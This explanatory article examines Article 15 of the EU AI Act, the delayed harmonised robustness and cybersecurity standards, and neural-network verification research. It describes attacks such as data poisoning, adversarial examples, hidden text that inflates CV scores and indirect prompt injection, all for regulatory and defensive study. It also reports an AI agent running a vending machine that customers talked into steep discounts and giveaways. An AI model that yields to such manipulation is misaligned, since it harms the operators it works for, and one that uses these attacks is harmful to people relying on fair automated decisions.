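# Robustness requirements for high-risk AI: redundancy, fail-safe design and defences against data poisoning and adversarial examples

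## What European law asks of high-risk AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems with light duties or none. High-risk systems must meet a list of requirements before their providers may sell them. (A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) Article 15 contains the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

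Software that screens job applicants is a high-risk system. Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for a few posts. One component extracts the text from each CV, a model trained on past hiring decisions scores that text, and a recruiter looks at the applications with the highest scores.

A system that scores CVs could fail without anyone intending harm. After an update, for example, the file reader might start dropping the right-hand column of two-column CVs. The model would then score only part of each one, no error message would appear, and the applicant would hear nothing more. Someone could also tamper with the training data to change how the trained model behaves, which is called data poisoning. For instance, the provider might buy extra training records from a supplier, and an outsider might have secretly added a few hundred invented ones in which graduates of a certain college always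 turn out well. Once the system is in use, an applicant could raise their score by adding text that the software can read but the recruiter cannot see. Researchers call such a file an adversarial example, meaning an input altered, often slightly, so that a model makes a mistake.

An engineer judging a defence against either kind of tampering needs a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. The applicant probably knows nothing about the inside of the model, can change one file and wants an interview. The person who invented the records can reach the data before training and wants to shift hundreds of decisions. A defence that stops one of them may not stop the other.

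An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including education, law enforcement, the administration of justice and employment, which covers the screener. A provider can exempt a system in these areas from the high-risk group by documenting that it poses no significant risk of harm, but that would be hard to argue for software that decides whose application gets read. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product.

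### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The European Commission's online edition of *Article 15* opens with a plain-language summary and a warning that the summary has no legal force. The summary states that high-risk systems "should be resilient" to faults, whereas the Article itself states that they "shall be as resilient as possible". In EU legislation, "shall" imposes a duty, "may" gives an option, and "where appropriate" makes a duty depend on the circumstances.

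Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical level and gives no method for finding one. Paragraph 2 leaves the method to the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. It does not name cybersecurity, which is covered, if at all, by "any other relevant performance metrics".

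Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but lets the provider choose the metrics. In the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that this choice also affects how robustness is measured, because researchers usually measure it as the gap between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on disturbed data. In an invented example, a CV screener assesses 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable. On intact CVs, it finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly passes 30 other people, so it is right about 960 applicants. After its file reader breaks, it finds only 10 of the 50 and still wrongly passes 30 others, so it is right about 930. The provider could report this as a fall in overall accuracy from 96% to 93%, or as a fall in the share of suitable applicants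 found from 80% to 20%.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. It also requires "technical and organisational measures" to achieve this.

Redundancy is optional under the same paragraph, which says that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions" and that these "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy means having extra components that can do the job if one fails, such as a second file reader of a different make or a pool of recruiters ready to read CVs by hand. A fail-safe system is designed to move to a state of low harm when something goes wrong. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms by which a system can "safely interrupt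 its operation" when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, and they are not binding, though the EU's Court of Justice gives them a good deal of weight. An engineer would not call a safe interruption redundancy, since nothing takes over the job. A CV screener that notices half-empty CVs and stops scoring has failed safe, but it has a backup only if recruiters then read the CVs.

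The wording makes redundancy optional, but leaving it out is still risky. If an inexpensive second reader would have caught the missing column, a provider that did not add one will struggle to argue that the system was as resilient as possible.

The rest of paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Their providers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. For example, a screener that retrains on the company's recent hires gets no data on how the people it rejected would have performed, so retraining won't correct an early mistake about a group of applicants. Nolte and colleagues note that a system with a fixed model can have feedback loops too. Applicants learn which phrases get through and start using them, so incoming CVs drift away from those the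 model was trained on. This part of paragraph 4 does not cover that case, but paragraph 1 probably does, since the drift reduces accuracy.

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must also include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for threats specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

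For the poisoned screener, the provider could prevent attacks by controlling who can add training records, detect them by searching the data for suspicious clusters, respond by suspending the model, and resolve the matter by retraining on a clean copy of the data. "Control for" is harder to interpret, but perhaps it means limiting whatever effect is left. The condition "where appropriate" applies to this list of measures, not to the duty of resilience in the first sentence. A provider who trains a model from scratch can therefore reasonably decide that measures against model poisoning are unnecessary, but the system must still be resilient.

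The paragraph has no threat model specifying which attackers count, so a provider could in principle meet the requirement against a clumsy applicant but fail it against a skilled one. It also doesn't define an AI-specific vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a non-AI one, such as a set of hand-written rules. Under this test, the hidden-text trick would not count, because a hand-written rule that counts keywords would be just as vulnerable to it. Yet the applicant's file is plainly an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The general duty in the first sentence would still cover the trick, so the gap mainly affects which measures the law prescribes, rather than whether the provider has to act.

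### Accident and intent

Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which the Act treats as resilience to unintended problems, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, which is resilience to deliberate interference. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. They call it non-adversarial when data are noisy or differ from the training data, and adversarial when someone has tampered with the input. Nolte and colleagues map the first onto paragraph 4 and the second onto paragraph 5 as a rough guide. The mapping is inexact because legal cybersecurity also includes matters that have little to do with models. Recital 76, as the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it, includes weaknesses in "the underlying ICT infrastructure", which would cover a stolen administrator password.

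Nolte and colleagues trace the split between robustness and cybersecurity through three documents. In 2019 the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group that the Commission had appointed, put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still had it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was the first of the three to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved attacks to cybersecurity. The older usage survives in Recital 27, where technical robustness still includes resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance. This history makes it likely that the drafters meant to separate robustness from cybersecurity, though it does not explain why.

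The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity is awkward in practice because the same weakness in a model can fall under both. Suppose the screener gives far too much weight to one phrase. The error is a matter of robustness if an honest applicant happens to use the phrase, but a matter of cybersecurity, with different legal wording, if an applicant who has heard about it pastes it in. Repairing the model fixes both problems.

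The line also conflicts with other EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cyber threat to include both accidental and deliberate causes. Yet under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under that older law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict here, and the two definitions do differ. The mismatch seems to do little harm, because a certificate broader than the AI Act's notion of cybersecurity still covers what Article 15(5) requires.

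It is also unclear which attackers paragraph 5 covers. Nolte and colleagues quote it as if it dealt with "malicious" third parties, but that word comes from Recital 76. The word in the Article is "unauthorised", which is broader in one way because it includes attackers who mean no harm. But it leaves open what the person must lack permission to do. The applicant with the hidden text was allowed to submit a CV. The sensible reading is that nobody gave permission to manipulate the score, and on that reading paragraph 5 applies. It fits less well when an employee of the provider tampers with the training data, because the employee is arguably not a third party.

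AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to tell an exploited vulnerability from a fault. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Staff talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The people who persuaded it were ordinary customers, and it is not obvious whether haggling with a machine exploits a vulnerability or uncovers a fault. A vending machine is not high-risk, but the same thing could happen to a system that is.

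### How strict is the duty?

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification, so that for faults "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible". This is an ordinary legal technique that gives effect to both phrases.

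They then bring in the rest of the Act, as they must. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 allows a balance between measures and accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Read with these articles, "possible" means roughly what current methods can achieve for this purpose without giving up too much elsewhere, which is close to what most people would have understood by "appropriate". The reading holds, but less follows from it than one might expect. Arguably, it still adds to what the provider has to explain. A provider held only to "appropriate" could defend the result as good enough, while one held to "as resilient as possible" also has to account for the workable measures it left out.

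The second claim is that the duty is stricter for faults than for attacks, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. That wording alone could equally support the opposite reading, since "shall be resilient" has no qualification, whereas "as resilient as possible" allows for some faults getting through. The claim has better support in the next sentence of paragraph 5, which requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and in paragraph 4's requirement for organisational measures, where paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. (Nolte and colleagues are unsure whether providers escape organisational measures against attacks, since other EU laws may require them and the organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duty to take them.) Paragraph 4 seems to demand more in the result, but paragraph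 5 prescribes the methods in far more detail.

They cautiously attribute the difference to control, since faults lie mainly within the provider's power and attacks do not. That explanation fits the broken file reader but not everything in paragraph 4, which extends to the environment in which the system operates. A provider has little control over whether an employer redesigns its application form, but a good deal over which training records it buys. It is still plausible that faults carry a slightly stricter duty, but that conclusion rests more on the structure of the two paragraphs than on the theory about control. No case law exists to test it because the requirements do not yet apply.

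The Act also does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle", which may or may not mean the same as "lifetime" in Article 12. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy or robustness at regular intervals and treating it as consistent if the variance is small. They leave it to future standards to set how much variance is allowed.

A limit on variance, whatever the threshold, can fail to distinguish a brief, severe failure from regular, smaller swings. Suppose one screener is right about 95% of applicants for 51 weeks and about 55% in one bad week. Its yearly average is 94.2%, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 5.5 percentage points. Another screener alternates weekly between 88.7% and 99.7%, and has the same average and standard deviation. Both would pass or fail any limit on variance together, although the first misjudged nearly half its applicants in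 one week. Because faults and attacks tend to arrive suddenly, the worst week is at least as informative as the variance for a duty that covers them.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are all poor measures of how well an AI agent performs, though robustness comes closest. They argue that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when it is sold and fairly stable risk afterwards. The screener more or less fits that assumption, but an agent that chooses its own tools and adapts over a long task may not.

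Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 applies to systems, while most research tests models. A model is only one component of a system, alongside the file reader, the database and the screen the recruiter looks at. They conclude that providers must assess each component individually and aggregate the results to derive the system's overall performance. Requiring individual assessments goes beyond the text, since paragraph 5 lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate but does not call for a separate assessment of every component. Aggregating the results would also miss the fault in the CV screener. Its model can pass every test on intact CVs, and its file reader can extract most text correctly, yet the system still turns people away because the file reader passes the model only half a page. Nolte and colleagues do mention interdependencies as a challenge, but this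 understates the problem, because the law regulates the assembled system and a provider who never tests it has no evidence about it.

Many providers will buy their system's most important component from another company. If the screener runs on a large language model, the model's supplier has some duties of its own. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty of robustness for these models. The company that builds the screener is therefore responsible for meeting all of paragraph 4. Article 25 gives that company some help by providing for a written agreement in which the supplier commits to giving it the information and technical access it needs.

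### When the duty begins

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as the screener and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products of Annex I. The regulation's title gives its date as 8 July 2026, the day of signature. Some commentators put the adoption in June because the European Parliament (2026) settled its position on 16 June and the Council of the EU followed on 29 June.

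The regulation left Article 15 unchanged; its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thinks they mostly helped the EU gain time. That is correct for the wording of Article 15, but not necessarily for its reach.

The Commission may now limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in regulated products where the law for that product already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger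 health or safety.

A new paragraph in Article 42 repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment for such products should still consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. There is no equivalent rule for the robustness requirements.

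The largest exception is for systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, Article 15 applies to that type and model only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A screener that first goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15. How long the exception lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change, and it is hard to say whether retraining the model on new data would count.

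## The standards meant to turn the law into tests

Article 15 sets no pass thresholds, so the maker of a CV screener cannot look up how many damaged or doctored files the software must handle. EU product law usually leaves such details to technical standards. According to the European Commission, this division dates from the "New Approach" of 1985, which limited legislation to essential requirements.

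A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the steps. The Commission sends a request to a European standards organisation, whose experts write a draft. Outsiders can then comment through their national standards body during a public enquiry, which is followed by a vote and publication. Finally, the Commission checks the text against the law before citing it.

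A standard has legal effect only once it is cited. A provider who follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. An authority would then have to show that the screener breaks the law even though it passed the standard's tests, whereas a maker who used its own tests would have to persuade the authority that they were good enough. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. The presumption covers only those provisions, and the provider still has to prove compliance with anything the annex leaves out. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use one takes on more work and legal risk.

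The Commission described to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the checklist it will apply before citing a standard for the AI Act. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and requirements must concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law. Meeting all of these criteria at once is hard for Article 15. Setting any pass mark for a CV screener means interpreting the word "appropriate", while a standard with no pass mark leaves the choice to the provider.

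### Three years of delay

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The request covers ten subjects and lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. Kroet (2025) had reported for Euronews in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

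In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025 to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and hold over any comments for the next version. That saves time, but a known mistake could get into the first edition. For example, if a commenter noticed that a test for hidden text misses white letters on a white background, a provider could still rely on the faulty test until the second edition came out,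 unless the Commission objected.

Explanations for the delay differ. At a committee meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated disputes over working methods and rules of participation. Elsewhere Smith adds that the EU wants standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". More experts would speed up the work if the Commission is right, but if the main problem is the missing state of the art, the committee cannot write down a reliable test until somebody has invented one. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the missing state of the art seems the more serious problem for resistance to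 attack.

One standard, EN 18286, is finished. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures by which a provider organises its work. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it as published in July 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. The others were still in development that month. A company could fully comply with EN 18286 and still sell a screener that reads only half of a two-column CV. The company would have a presumption of conformity for its quality management under Article 17, but none for robustness under Article 15.

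Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards fail. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Slides released by the Council of the EU mention transitional guidelines for the most delayed subjects. Such guidelines would help a provider decide what to test, but they carry no presumption of conformity.

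The Ombudsman examined the secrecy of the process after Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The Commission replied that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. In the decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

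This matters for the quality of the tests, because outside researchers often find the weaknesses in a defence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only after a standard is cited, so outsiders get free access to a test only once it has legal effect. Before that, they depend mostly on the public enquiry.

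### The cybersecurity draft

The draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282, where "pr" means it is not yet final. In late 2025 the Commission concluded that the text could not yet support a presumption of conformity, and the drafters rewrote it. The new version went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The quality-management standard was cited at least eleven weeks after it was published. A similar interval would put the citation of prEN 18282 in April 2027 at the earliest, eight months before the screener has to comply in December.

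The enquiry draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a sequence of steps for providers. In an invented example, the maker of the CV screener first records the circumstances: strangers send in the files and have a lot to gain from a high score. It then identifies a vulnerability (the software reads text that a recruiter cannot see) and a threat (an applicant adds such text). It estimates the risk from how likely this is and how much it would harm the other applicants. Finally, it chooses measures, tests them and documents the results.

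The clause on measures follows Article 15(5) closely. It has a separate part for each of the five threats named in the Article, and each part covers the law's five verbs in order, from "prevent" to "control". Another part deals with threats to generative models, including large language models.

Some of the draft's definitions settle points that the Act leaves open. A "control" is a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system looks up while in use, whereas the Act mentions only training data. The hidden text in a CV fits awkwardly into the definition of an adversarial example, which requires a "small perturbation", because an applicant could hide several paragraphs. But hidden keywords that raise a score would count as model evasion, the draft's broader term for any attack that changes a system's correct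 behaviour on particular inputs. A hidden instruction to a language model would count as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a document that the system will later read.

In other places the draft is narrower than the Article. Its definition of cybersecurity takes the word "malicious" from Recital 76, so it may not cover someone who manipulates a system out of curiosity, although the introduction keeps the Article's term "unauthorized". The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which a provider will have to cover by other means.

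According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. One of the four principles in its introduction seems to weaken that claim by letting the provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation. The reason given is that methods are not equally mature for every type of system. That is true, and a rigid list would sometimes require defences that nobody knows how to build. But the provider is the first to judge whether a technique is attainable, and it would also have to pay for that technique.

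A standard can set objective criteria and still let providers choose their own measures if the criteria apply to results. For instance, a criterion might allow hidden text to lift no more than one applicant in a thousand over the interview threshold. The provider could then use any defence that achieved this, and an assessor could check the figure. If the criteria only describe measures, they no longer apply when a provider replaces a measure, and the assessor has to judge the provider's argument for the replacement. The clause headed "Acceptance criteria" covers all types of attack and all high-risk systems in less than a page.

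The testing clause has headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Another heading, "Attacker knowledge assumptions", covers part of the threat model that Article 15(5) lacks.

Two other documents cover many of the same topics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they happen. It is useful for working out what to test, but it sets no requirements. EN 304 223, by the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, arranged by stage from design to end of life. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A provider could build on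 their attack list and security practices now, but could not be sure that an authority would accept the result.

### The robustness draft

Work on robustness is much further behind. The committee first planned a single standard, prEN 18229-2, for both accuracy and robustness. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 15 May 2025 as the project's start date on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. A comment period on the joint draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. ETUC expected the public enquiry to open in February 2026.

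The committee then divided the work differently. By July 2026 Luxembourg's data sheet listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy now has its own part, Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is Part 5, prEN 18229-5, which DIN records as begun on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed. DIN also lists a draft of Part 2 dated January 2027 that still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its summary is about transparency, so the draft probably doesn't contain robustness tests.

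The quality-management standard took almost a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a robustness draft would have had to enter enquiry by about the beginning of December 2026 to be usable when the screener's duty begins. The committee can build on the old joint draft and the comments on it. Still, the duty to withstand faults, arguably the stricter one, is further from having a test than the duty to withstand attacks.

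In the meantime, providers can turn to ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Genorma's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes Part 1 as background about existing methods and the formal methods in Part 2 as a way to "prove robustness properties". Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2025).

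For the CV screener, a formal method might prove that no change of up to three words can move a particular CV from rejection to interview. A statistical method would try a few thousand such changes and estimate how often the decision flips. The proof covers every change within the limit, including the one an attacker would look for, while the estimate describes only changes like those in the sample. Parts 2 and 3 are about selecting, applying and managing these methods. Choosing the three-word limit and the number of flips to tolerate is a separate decision that depends on what the system is for.

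### Robust in what respect, and against what?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that no general standard can make that decision. In their view, robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, and a claim that a system is robust means little until the provider specifies the "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance has to stay stable) and the "robustness to what" (which disturbances the system has to withstand). They report that Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do.

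They illustrate the first half with a video filter for children and a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning nearly everything it lets through should be harmless, even if it blocks some good videos. The shoplifting system may need high recall, which means catching most shoplifters even if it raises some false alarms.

For example, suppose a filter checks 1,000 videos, of which 900 are harmless. On sharp video it lets through 810 harmless ones and 4 harmful ones. On blurred video it lets through 594 harmless ones and 3 harmful ones. Its precision is 99.5% both times, so for protecting children it is robust to blur. But its recall, the share of harmless videos it lets through, falls from 90% to 66%. With the same fall in recall, a shoplifting detector that used to miss a tenth of shoplifters would miss about a third.

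Disturbances vary just as much from one use to another. A medical system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues say that the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, it makes sense to test a system with typing errors if it processes text, but not if it processes images.

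They therefore propose several layers. General standards would define principles and terms, and standards for particular fields would identify the risks and point to suitable tests. A repository of methods and benchmarks would accept additions from providers so it could keep up with research. They note that the Commission's request allows for specifications by sector.

The case for general standards is partly practical. CEN and CENELEC have not delivered ten general standards on time, and separate ones for hiring, credit, education and policing would need more experts, who are already scarce. Many faults, such as missing data or a component that changes after an update, are also common to all these fields. A constantly changing repository would be hard to combine with a presumption of conformity, because providers and courts need to know which text applied on the day of sale. Providers who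 can propose tests also have an incentive to propose ones that their products pass.

A general standard could also meet much of the objection by requiring each provider to specify what must stay stable and against what, and to give reasons. The cybersecurity draft already works somewhat like this, because it starts from the particular system's circumstances. An assessor could then at least check whether the tests match that specification. But the standard would not settle how large a loss of performance is acceptable, so two makers of CV screeners could set very different limits and both follow it. Tamponi and colleagues seem to be right that unless somebody sets limits for each field, providers will set their own.

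Their scheme, like the ISO/IEC 24029 series, deals mainly with changes to a model's input, whereas Article 15(4) also covers faults inside the system. Testing a model on blurred images or misspelled words will not show whether a second file reader takes over when the first one breaks. Tests for that kind of failure come from functional safety, an older branch of engineering whose standards ISO and IEC are now extending to AI.

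## What can be proved about a model under attack

If every word of a 400-word CV has 20 plausible substitutes, there are about 85 billion ways to change three words. No tester could try them all on a CV-screening model, but a proof can cover them all. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It guarantees that a prediction cannot change under any attack within stated limits.

Interest in robustness certificates grew after stronger attacks broke many defences that had seemed to work, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts. A failed attack shows only that the model withstood that particular attack. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within its limits.

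### Measuring the size of a change

Most of this research concerns images. The usual guarantee is that a model gives the same answer for an image and for every altered version within a distance ε (epsilon) of it. A norm measures that distance. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel value by 3 steps of brightness, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 7. Researchers usually scale brightness from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 2 steps.

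The norm determines which changes the attacker may make to a picture. A small ℓ∞ limit allows a faint change to the whole picture but rules out a single bright dot. An ℓ2 limit of 1 allows the dot, but any change to the whole picture must be extremely faint.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which the guarantee holds. It is never higher than robust accuracy, the share that the model still gets right when someone attacks each input within the same limits.

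### Checking every case

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In many networks, the neuron then applies ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an analyst knew which sums were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each sum can be positive or negative, so *n* neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

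Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Particular networks can still be manageable. Their program, also called Reluplex, temporarily lets neurons break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when a neuron keeps needing repair. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

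The program Reluplex was tested on 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still left gaps between the simulated cases. Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. One property took about 110 hours in total to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

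Another property was false for 35 networks. The developers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The mathematics was correct, but the property did not quite describe the behaviour they needed. A provider that orders a proof has the same problem, since somebody must first write down exactly what the system should do.

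### Passing bounds through the layers

Most current tools calculate bounds. They start with the range of values an attacker can give each input, calculate the range of every neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. A tiny network from Katz and colleagues illustrates the method. It has one input, *x*, and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and its output is their sum. Suppose *x* can range from −1 to 1, and the owner wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

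Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1. A tool that used only this bound would fail to certify a safe network. Methods that can fail in this way but should never certify an unsafe network are called conservative.

Splitting the range solves the problem. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so the output is at most 1. The same limit holds when *x* is between −1 and 0, because the first neuron is then always 0. This technique, called branch and bound, checks separate cases only where the bounds are too loose.

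A tool can also avoid the split by keeping a formula for each neuron instead of a plain range. When *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels *x* and gives an upper bound of exactly 1.

### How far verification has come

Researchers have compared neural network verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 edition. A year later the competition had grown to 13 tools and 3,618 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. In the main track it settled 3,164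 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems about the aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winner also solved all 18 problems about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), though some of these problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

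Small models can also be hard to verify. The competition included two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as large language models but fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The competition's winner proved 123 of 200 properties of these models. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but that result may not be reliable. The organisers score a claimed proof as wrong only if someone produces a counterexample, and the designers of this problem set had removed nearly all images for which they could find one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

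No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties of three networks that recognise traffic signs. The winning tool found adversarial examples for 36 of the properties.

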